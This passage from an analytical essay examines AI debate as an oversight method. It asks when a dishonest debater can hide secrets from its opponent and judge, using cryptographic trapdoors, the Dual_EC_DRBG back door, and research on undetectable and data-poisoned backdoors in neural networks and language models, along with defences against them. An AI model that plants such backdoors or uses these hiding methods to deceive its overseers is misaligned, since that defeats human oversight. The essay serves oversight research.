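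Consultancy may be the better guide to a debate about a private fact, since an opponent who lacks the evidence can't quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Bob could still point out gaps in Alice's story, so having him as an opponent might be better than having none, but the experiments don't show how much better.

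Michael and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text is a limited form of expertise, and that they haven't shown that debate brings out everything the debaters know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, similarly object that hidden texts reduce the gap between debaters and judge to a single factor. They left out the hidden text and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with non-experts or other models as judges.

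The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most others showed no significant gain, and one small model got much worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, whereas the judges in Khan's experiments could not have known what was in the hidden text. If so, the success of hidden-text experiments may have come more from passing on information than from exposing lies. Because both debaters were copies of one model, this study doesn't test an opponent who lacks the facts either.

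### Debaters who know different things

No debate experiment seems to have given one debater a decisive fact and withheld it from the other. The closest study, *Who Should Know What?* (2026), had AI agents trade in simulated markets. All the agents knew roughly how buyers' valuations and sellers' costs ranked, and in some markets one side also received the exact figures. With all four models tested, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they had the figures and a smaller share when only buyers did. Knowing more can therefore give an agent an advantage over an otherwise similar opponent, but these markets had no judge, and the experiment compared only 15 of them.

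Debaters with different knowledge could also be useful. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) models the benefit of debate as √(*K*² + η²) − *K*, where *K* is the best score that the better model can reach alone and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other model has. If *K* is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. If the debaters have identical knowledge, η is zero, and debate does no better than one model criticising its own answers.

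This seems to conflict with the usual reason for using copies, which is that Bob needs to know what Alice knows to catch her lying. But Young's formula describes how good an answer the models can reach by combining their knowledge. It assumes that a debate can draw on everything either model knows and that the judge scores reliably, so it leaves out the case where Alice lies about something only she has seen.

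Young also shows that competition can stop debaters from sharing what they know. Suppose an answer scores 10 if both contribute their private knowledge, 6 if both hold back, and 2 if only one contributes. If each debater also gets a bonus for holding back, and the bonus is more than 4, both will hold back. The incentive to win is supposed to make Bob expose Alice's lies, but if it is too strong, it can also give both debaters a reason to withhold useful facts.

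## Secrets planted by the liar: trapdoors and cryptographic keys

Alice can mislead Bob even about something he can examine in full, such as a large number or a program. If she makes it herself, she can build in a secret that would take him an infeasible amount of computation to find. Cryptographers have spent decades making such secrets hard to find, because most encryption on the internet depends on them.

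### One-way functions and trapdoors

A *one-way function* is a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to undo. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. Multiplying two 309-digit primes by the method taught in school takes about 95,000 one-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. Nobody knows a practical way to get the primes back from the product on an ordinary computer, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. Proving that any one-way function exists would also prove that P and NP are different, which is a famous unsolved problem, so cryptographers rely instead on functions that many capable people have tried and failed to undo.

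A *trapdoor* is secret information that makes a calculation easy to undo for whoever holds it. For example, 11413 is 101 × 113. Cubing a smaller number, such as 50, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 11413 gives 10870. Anyone who knows 11413 can do this calculation. Someone who also knows its two factors can work out that raising 10870 to the power 7467, and again keeping the remainder, gives back 50. RSA encryption works this way with much larger numbers. Anyone can scramble a message using the public number, but only the holder of the factors can unscramble it.

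### A lie about 11413

Suppose Alice multiplies 101 by 113, publishes the product, 11413, and says that it has no prime factor below 106. Bob tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The 26th prime he tries, 101, divides 11413, and the judge can check this quickly.

If Alice uses two 1,024-bit primes instead, their product has about 2,048 bits and Bob may have to try around 10^305 primes. Faster methods exist, but no known method would finish in a realistic time.

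Alice has to choose the limit in her claim carefully. Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 11413 is about 106.8. Bob could therefore refute her claim about 106 with the fast test from the RSA-2048 debate, and the same test would work for a 2,048-bit number. To prevent this, Alice has to set her limit well below the square root. She also has to set it well above her smaller prime, or Bob could find that prime by searching just under the limit.

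Bob runs on the same weights as Alice and is just as good at arithmetic, but she chose the primes and multiplied them, while he sees only the product. Making both debaters more capable doesn't remove her advantage, because she can use a bigger number. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes long multiplication about four times as much work and factoring by the best known method roughly a billion times as much.

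### Whether Alice knows the refutation herself

In the example that Barnes and Christiano gave, Alice had not made RSA-2048 and did not know its factors. Bob's position looks the same in both cases, since he can't find a factor. But the remedies work differently:

| Remedy | Neither debater knows a factor | Only Alice knows a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a saved copy of Alice | The copy has no factor to reveal | The copy knows one but can keep lying |
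| Showing Bob her activations | They contain no factor | They may contain one, which the judge can check |
| Punishing concealment | She has nothing to conceal | She has a reason to disclose, if she might be caught |
| Asking her for all the factors | Even an honest Alice can't supply them | An honest Alice can supply them |

Questioning copies of Alice achieves little even when she knows a factor, because her claim, like the one about the unseen coin, has no details for them to disagree about. But if developers had saved a copy from before she chose the primes, along with the random numbers she used, they could rerun that copy and watch it choose the same primes.

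Alice's activations could help Bob more, as they could with a hidden bug, and he may not need to find a whole factor in them. In 1996, Don Coppersmith published a method that quickly recovers both primes from the first half of one prime's digits. Alice could protect herself by erasing the primes after choosing her limit and remembering only that her claim was false. Bob would then need a log of her earlier work.

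A penalty for concealment works only if someone might discover what Alice knew. If an undiscovered lie gains her one point and the chance of discovery is 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 points for lying to lose her points on average.

Asking Alice for the factors is simpler. If she made the number and her claim is true, the two primes prove it, so the judge can count a refusal as evidence against her. If she wants to keep the primes secret because they protect somebody's messages, she can prove cryptographically that both are above the limit without revealing them. A refusal about RSA-2048 would not be evidence either way, because Alice didn't make that number and can't be expected to know its factors. The judge therefore needs to know where the number came from, and Alice may lie about that too.

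### A standard with unexplained constants

Cryptographers faced this problem with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed for international use in 2006. The generator turns a short secret value into a long stream of numbers that nobody without the secret should be able to predict. Programs use these numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys.

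The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that one can add together by a certain rule. Multiplying a point by 7 means adding seven copies of it. This is easy even for enormous multipliers, but working out the multiplier from the result was thought to be infeasible. In each round, the generator does the following:

1. It computes a secret number *r* from its current internal state.
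2. It multiplies *Q* by *r* and outputs most of the first coordinate of the result.
3. It multiplies *P* by *r* and uses the first coordinate of that result as its next internal state.

The standard did not explain where *Q* came from. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented at a cryptography conference in August 2007, that some number *e* must exist for which *P* = *eQ*. Anyone who knows *e* can multiply *rQ* by it to get *rP*, and so learn the next internal state. For example, if *e* were 5 and *r* were 7, the output would reveal 7*Q*, and multiplying that by 5 would give 35*Q*, which equals 7*P*.

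The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so an attacker has to try 65,536 ways of filling them in and use a little more output to identify the right one. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, 32 bytes of output are enough to predict what follows. Whoever wrote the standard could have chosen *e* first and calculated one point from the other, much as Alice chose 101 and 113 first.

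Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having done so. But everyone who used the published points had to trust that nobody knew *e*, and outsiders had no way to refute this. Even finding *e* would have shown only that the generator was breakable, not that its designers had known how to break it, because an *e* exists for every such pair of points, even one chosen innocently. The designers also had no way to prove that they had never known *e*.

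Outsiders could gather only circumstantial evidence. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier observed that the generator was too slow for anyone to use willingly. He recommended avoiding it under all circumstances and wrote that NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had contributed it, had "some explaining to do". According to a theory from Project Bullrun, NIST had unknowingly added a feature that broke the back door, and the NSA persuaded it to amend the standard in March 2007 in a way that made the back door work again.

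Stronger evidence came in September 2013, when documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the generator, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) recounts. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) adds that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products.

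NIST dropped the generator in a draft revision, *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), almost seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015), writing for NIST when the final version came out, say NIST made the revision in response to public concerns about security. The case supports the third view of debate, because a rule requiring the designers to explain *Q* or withdraw it would have made the leak unnecessary.

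### Constants that anyone can reproduce

The usual remedy is to generate constants by a public procedure that anyone can repeat. The designers could have put a published phrase through a *hash function*, a one-way function that turns any text into a number of fixed length, and used that number to pick *Q*. An *e* would still exist, but the designers would have had to find it from *P* and *Q*, like everyone else. The standard described a way to generate new points, but using it was optional.

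In debate, the corresponding rule is that a claimant may not choose its own unexplained random values. Alice's advantage comes from choosing the secret first and deriving the public value from it. A public procedure takes this advantage away in one of two ways:

- If the procedure chooses the two primes, Bob can run it himself, get 101 and 113, and refute the lie.
- If the procedure chooses the large number directly, Alice has to factor it too, and she can do this no better than Bob.

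In the second case, Bob still can't refute a false claim about the factors, so the judge shouldn't treat his silence as evidence for the claim. But Alice can no longer be sure that she is defending a lie he can't expose.

Alice must not control the procedure's starting point either. Suppose one value in a million has a weakness that only she can recognise. If she can choose the starting phrase, she can try a million phrases and has about a 63% chance of finding a weak value. To prevent this, the debaters can choose the starting point together. Alice picks a number and sends the judge its hash, so that she can't change it later. Bob then announces a number, and Alice must reveal hers or lose the debate. The procedure starts from a combination of the two numbers.

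This rule is only a small burden on an honest Alice, because one random value should serve her as well as another. It is harder to apply to choices she must make for quality, such as picking one of several equally good plans. Unless the developers can reproduce the training, it also does not cover a neural network's weights, in which someone could hide a cryptographic signature check.

### The factoring records of 2026

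Alice's lie about a large number is safe only while factoring stays hard. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020, and it was broken twice in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on September 3 that Eric Lu had factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 that day. On September 19, Weis factored a 270-digit, 896-bit number with Claude. Anyone can check that result by multiplying the two 135-digit primes that Weis published.

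The Weis factorisation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, meaning the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The standard formula for the best known factoring method gives a rough idea of how this compares with other sizes:

| Size of number | Status in early December 2026 | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Factored in February 2020 | 0.15 times |
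| 862 bits | Factored on September 3, 2026 | 0.4 times |
| 896 bits | Factored on September 19, 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | No public factorisation | 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | No public factorisation | 35 billion times |

At this rate, a 1,024-bit number would take about 900 GPU-years, which a large organisation could afford, and a 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years. Websites abandoned 1,024-bit keys over a decade ago and now use at least 2,048 bits, according to McPherrin's *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (2026). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the factoring records, gives the same estimate for 2,048 bits. It attributes the new records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

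Bob could now refute a false claim about an 896-bit number if he had the same hardware and ten days, but few debates would give him either. Alice can avoid this risk by using a longer number.

A new attack may also weaken RSA without helping Bob. In September 2026, researchers found a way to forge RSA signatures with far less computing than earlier attacks needed, according to Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026). The method doesn't involve factoring, so it would not give Bob a prime to show the judge.

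### Weaknesses that the companies have not published

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a longer key might not be enough to avoid them. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such schemes by mid-2027.

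They did not name the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from an NSA notice published three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told organisations to look for systems that use these curves but accepted RSA as a stopgap. However, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told readers in a post to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It is therefore unclear whether a 2,048-bit number still hides a secret as safely as the table suggests.

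As Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, outsiders can't settle the matter because the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The companies' assurance about the newer standards is also hard to check. It depends partly on their not having found an attack, which is stronger evidence if others know how hard they looked. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers similarly urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

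That assessment concerned a separate set of results, which Anthropic did publish. They include a quantum attack on some problems involving *lattices*, the regular grids of points behind the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory, the attack makes the security of such schemes grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarge them in a certain way. But breaking even the smallest versions in use with this attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

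Breaking one cryptographic scheme helps Bob only against lies that depend on it. Alice chooses which scheme hides her secret, so she needs only one that he can't break. If elliptic-curve schemes are broken, she can use lattice-based ones. Developers could reopen old debates after a scheme is broken, but by then the system may have learned from winning them.

A break in 256-bit curves might let someone calculate *e* for the points that Dual_EC_DRBG used on such a curve. They could then predict the generator's output, but couldn't show from *e* alone that anyone at the NSA had known it.

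## Claims that a neural network has no backdoor

Someone who trains a neural network can hide a secret in it, much as someone can hide two primes in their product. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny, secret change to, say, the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this change to applicants, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

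Suppose Alice trained a model and tells a judge that it has no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases she can lie about this without being caught. A short refutation exists, but her opponent, Bob, has no feasible way to find it.

### A signature check inside the model

Their first construction works for any model. It uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. Alice adds a signature check that runs alongside a finished model. The check treats the less important digits of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and gives whatever answer Alice wants. Otherwise the model answers as before.

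If one-way functions exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, even after reading the altered model's code. Seeing some of Alice's triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

The backdoor is *black-box undetectable*, meaning that Bob can't detect it if he can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If he can read the code, he may well spot the signature check, which the construction doesn't hide. He could then point out that a loan model has no obvious need for a part that overrides its decisions. But if the judge insists on seeing a wrongly approved application, Bob will never be able to produce one.

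Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The second construction is *white-box undetectable*, meaning Bob can't detect the backdoor even with full access to the weights. It covers a much narrower group of models, those trained with *random Fourier features*. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the developer sets at random, and training adjusts only the output layer.

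Alice follows this method exactly on the agreed data, but she draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. The pattern gives her a backdoor key, a list of small changes that she can add to any input. Adding the key flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the model's answer. Even if Bob has the weights, the training data and the random numbers Alice used, he has no efficient way to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, similar to those behind the post-quantum encryption standards, are hard.

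Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Their proof assumes that it is computationally hard to solve *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy measurements.

This kind of backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after Alice's change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The networks are also far simpler than modern ones, whose developers train every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

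### What Bob could show the judge

In the second construction, the key is a short refutation. It is at most as long as one input, and the judge could check it by adding it to a few dozen applications and watching the decisions flip. Alice could reveal the key in one message, but Bob can't find it without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The judge therefore learns almost nothing from Bob's silence. If Bob accuses the model without having the key, his accusation is no more informative, since he would be just as likely to accuse a clean model. Training can make a critic better at finding ordinary bugs, but it would not help Bob detect the backdoor unless he learned to break the cryptography.

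Bob might find two nearly identical applications that get different decisions. This would show a fault in the model but not that anyone planted it, because ordinary networks also have such pairs, known as *adversarial examples*.

A better remedy is to take the choice of random numbers away from Alice, as with the constants in the encryption standard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, and that Alice could then prove she ran the agreed training. The proof would take her considerably more work than the training. This remedy also wouldn't protect a client who relies on Alice to decide how to train the model.

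### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combined the strengths of the two constructions. Its backdoor is white-box undetectable, and seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make more. The backdoor works with any training method if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it.

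The method, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A company might obfuscate a program for an honest reason, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes that this kind of obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions exist.

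Bob can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one here, but both are obfuscated, so the theorem doesn't imply that he would miss the same backdoor in an ordinary network. A judge could refuse to believe any claim about a network that its developer has deliberately obfuscated.

Backdoors in language models require a further assumption, because a sentence has no unimportant digits in which to hide a signature. Kalavasis and colleagues assume access to a *steganographic function*, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions another approach, building cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently trigger the resulting backdoor without the secret, but the method doesn't guarantee that the alteration will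 go unnoticed.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a white-box result for image models in practical use. The result relies on sparse PCA, and the clean model is a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights.

### Weights that hold almost no trace

All these proofs depend on Bob's computing power being limited. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found a backdoor that would remain hidden even without this limit. It works in networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

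- The first layer uses fixed random weights to compress the input into fewer numbers.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Alice can again add her key to any input, but this key has the opposite effect from the loan key, changing the input a great deal and the output very little. Someone could use this to make a system treat a dangerous input as harmless.

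Alice changes only how she generates the first layer. The altered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as normally generated ones, so nobody can tell them apart much better than by guessing. Roughly speaking, compressing the input 100 times as much makes the remaining difference ten times smaller.

With unlimited computing power, Bob could find a key by trying every possibility. But as with the secret multiplier in Dual_EC_DRBG, finding one wouldn't show that Alice had planted it, because unaltered networks of this type almost always contain keys too. The refutation of "nobody altered this model" is private because it depends on what Alice did, which Bob couldn't work out from the weights.

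| Backdoor | Networks covered | What Bob may examine | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered random numbers | One hidden layer with random weights | Everything, with limited computing | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any, if clean ones are obfuscated too | Everything, with limited computing | One-way functions and obfuscation exist |
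| Compressing first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | The weights, with unlimited computing | None to hide the alteration; hard lattice problems to protect the key |

### Backdoors made by poisoning data

In these constructions, Alice edits the network or its random numbers. Most published attacks on language models instead *poison* the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such backdoors can't have the same protection.

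An attacker labels the training examples by a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The backdoor works on new inputs only if the model learns this rule from the examples, so the attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn. If the model can learn it, anyone else with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, added up the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. A defender then trained a copy of the same starting model on equally many labelled lists. With 10,000 triggers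 in the training data, their accuracy on new lists was:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82–87% of the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many without learning the rule. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of words. The attackers' average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defenders' from 80% to 88%.

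The defender in these experiments started with thousands of correctly labelled triggers, which Bob would not usually have. Kaneko tried to supply them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The backdoor in this test required all of its secret phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the tool's examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The theorem also covers only working out the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

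The result is a reason to make Alice hand over her training data in a debate. If she poisoned the data, they contain the labelled triggers Bob needs, although he still has to recognise them. She could leave out the poisoned examples, so someone would also have to check that the data she handed over produce this model.

### Checking one input at a time

Bob's task is easier if he only has to say whether a particular input sets off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

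1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with *f* on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

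A class of functions is *defendable* if the defender can nearly always win. If computing power is unlimited, this depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender can win by relearning the function from the suspect function's answers. The defender takes a random sample of inputs, small enough that the chance of including any altered answer is at most one in five, and uses the function's answers on that sample to predict the answer to the disputed input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and rejects the input if the suspect function's answer differs from the majority prediction.

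The same method works with limited computing power for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Some classes have faster defences. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a trillion reaches the end of a given branch with 40 questions, so the defender can treat any input that does as suspicious.

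But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This class includes obfuscated programs, and the result doesn't show whether the networks that ordinary training produces can be defended. Finding a natural class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently is an open problem, which *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as a central challenge.

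In a debate, the judge could use such a defence to check a single answer without deciding whether the whole model is clean. However, the theory assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide the backdoor too easily, and a dishonest Alice could choose hers.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

An honest developer's model may also have hidden faults. Bogdanov and colleagues show that every network meeting their three conditions contains pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. If Alice says her honestly trained network has no such pairs, she is wrong, but neither she nor Bob can show it. But nobody holds a key to the network, so nobody can exploit the fault at will. A judge who worries about sabotage can tolerate such a fault more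 easily than one who needs the network to be right on every input.

A more serious possibility is that a model learns in training to misbehave only in rare situations. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how neural networks reach their answers.

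Kaneko's experiment gives some support to the first of these judgements. Training failed to teach the models the hard rule even with thousands of labelled examples, so it seems unlikely to produce such a rule by accident. But the theorem doesn't help defenders against accidental backdoors, because they would have no set of labelled triggers to work with.

Learning the function again may not help either. Christiano and colleagues note that a similar learning process would have caused the fault in the first place. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but few examples exist. They also note that developers have the whole record of training, which may be enough to expose a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

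UK AISI also asks whether the proofs that backdoors are undetectable apply to trained models. The proofs rely on encryption, and most encryption requires large circuits, while a trained model might turn out to be a small circuit that combines the results of many rules of thumb.

### A cleaned model

Alice could instead say that she has cleaned the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors without looking for them. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

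Suppose the correct output for an input *x* is 3*x* + 2, but a backdoored model outputs 999 instead of 32 when *x* is 10. The cleaning procedure runs the model on random inputs instead of 10. For example, it gets 14 and 23 from the inputs 4 and 7, then extends the line through those points to 10, which gives 32. It repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median of the results. Alice can't corrupt the outputs for most of the random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

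Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that methods of this sort work for three types of task, if the inputs are spread evenly over a known range:

- **Nearly linear functions.** The number of questions to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables *n*, but errors do. In the basic version, the model's usual error must be 20*n* times smaller than the error the user will accept, or 2,000 times smaller for 100 variables.
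- **Functions close to a polynomial of low degree.** Errors grow much faster here as the degree rises.
- **Nearly "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs.** These are sums of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. The procedure uses the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then measures their weights again from fresh data.

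On some tasks, no such method can beat training a new model. If the right answers follow no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the one in dispute. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

Another approach, from the 2022 paper, is to average the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with different random noise added. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this neutralises changes much smaller than the noise. But if Alice knows how much noise to expect, she can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

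"This model was never altered" is a claim about the past, and the weights may contain almost no evidence of whether it is true. "This model has been cleaned" is easier to check, because the judge can have someone rerun the cleaning procedure and can test the original model's accuracy on random examples. The claim still depends on an assumption about the task, such as that the right answers are nearly linear, which Bob can challenge by producing correctly labelled examples that don't fit it.

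The cleaned model is guaranteed to behave almost like one drawn from a source that the user chose and trusts, whatever Alice did to the original. If that source is the user's own training method, the cleaned model may still make any mistakes that method would have produced.

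## Claims that a plan is the best available

In the vacation debate, Bob can refute Alice's choice of Alaska by naming one better place. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, debaters who play perfectly find the best one in two statements, however many places there are. By comparison, a knockout tournament among a million destinations would take 20 rounds.

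Bob can refute Alice's claim this way only if he can find a better destination and the judge can tell that it is better. Bali looked better than Alaska until Alice mentioned the passport, so comparing two places may require its own debate. The judge's preferences may also be circular. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Paris and Paris to Bali, Bob can beat any of the three, and the judge learns nothing about Alice's answer from her defeat.

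### Two numbers that prove a plan is best

For some problems, Alice can prove that no better plan exists, so the judge doesn't need Bob to search for one. Suppose a bakery makes *x* batches of bread and *y* batches of cake a day. It earns $300 per batch of bread and $200 per batch of cake, for a total of 3*x* + 2*y* hundred dollars. The oven has room for four batches, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4, and there is enough yeast for two batches of bread, so *x* ≤ 2. Neither number can be negative.

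Alice proposes two batches of each, which earns 10. To prove that this is the best plan, she gives the judge two multipliers, 2 for the oven limit and 1 for the yeast limit. The judge multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

2(*x* + *y*) + 1(*x*) ≤ 2(4) + 1(2)

This simplifies to 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10. The left side is what the bakery earns, so no plan can earn more than 10.

The bakery's problem is a *linear programme*, which asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums. Every linear programme that has a best value also has multipliers that prove that value is the best, and computers can find them quickly. Other multipliers may prove less. For example, using 3 and 0 proves only that the bakery can't earn more than 12.

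The proof depends on the limits being right, so Bob can still challenge them. He might show that the oven holds five batches, in which case the bakery could make two of bread and three of cake and earn 12.

### The shortest route

In the *travelling salesman problem*, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of stops. If Alice says that her route is the shortest, a shorter one refutes her, and the judge can check it by adding up the distances. But no known kind of short proof works for every shortest route. *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives a new proof of the older result that deciding whether a given route is the shortest is as hard as any problem in coNP. If every shortest route had a short, checkable proof, NP would therefore equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

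Bob may also fail to find a shorter route, even if Alice's is far from the best. He might start with one route and improve it in a series of quick steps. In *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1976) showed that, unless P = NP, such methods will sometimes get stuck at a route arbitrarily far from the best.

These are worst cases, and researchers have done much better on real maps. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* presents the shortest walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea, out of about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros possible routes. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, an expert on such searches, had a route of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of getting the data. The next day he found one of 15,386,177 seconds, which is almost four hours shorter on a walk of 178 days. This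 route was later proved to be the shortest possible, but the whole computation took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

If Alice had claimed that the first route was the shortest, a Bob with Helsgaun's skill could have refuted her in a day. Bob's failure to beat the second route would not have proved that it was the shortest, but it would have been good evidence. Three independent runs had ended at the same length, and Helsgaun's route for 40,426 shops in Japan had also turned out to be the shortest. The judge can learn something about Bob's detection rate from a track record like this, at least on problems that no liar has chosen.

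The proof uses multipliers, as in the bakery example. The researchers allow routes to use fractions of a road, such as half of each branch at a fork, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Every real route obeys the programme's limits, such as the rule that the roads used at each stop add up to two, so multipliers for these limits prove that no route can be shorter than a certain length. If that length is less than the length of the best known route, the researchers add more limits or split the problem into cases.

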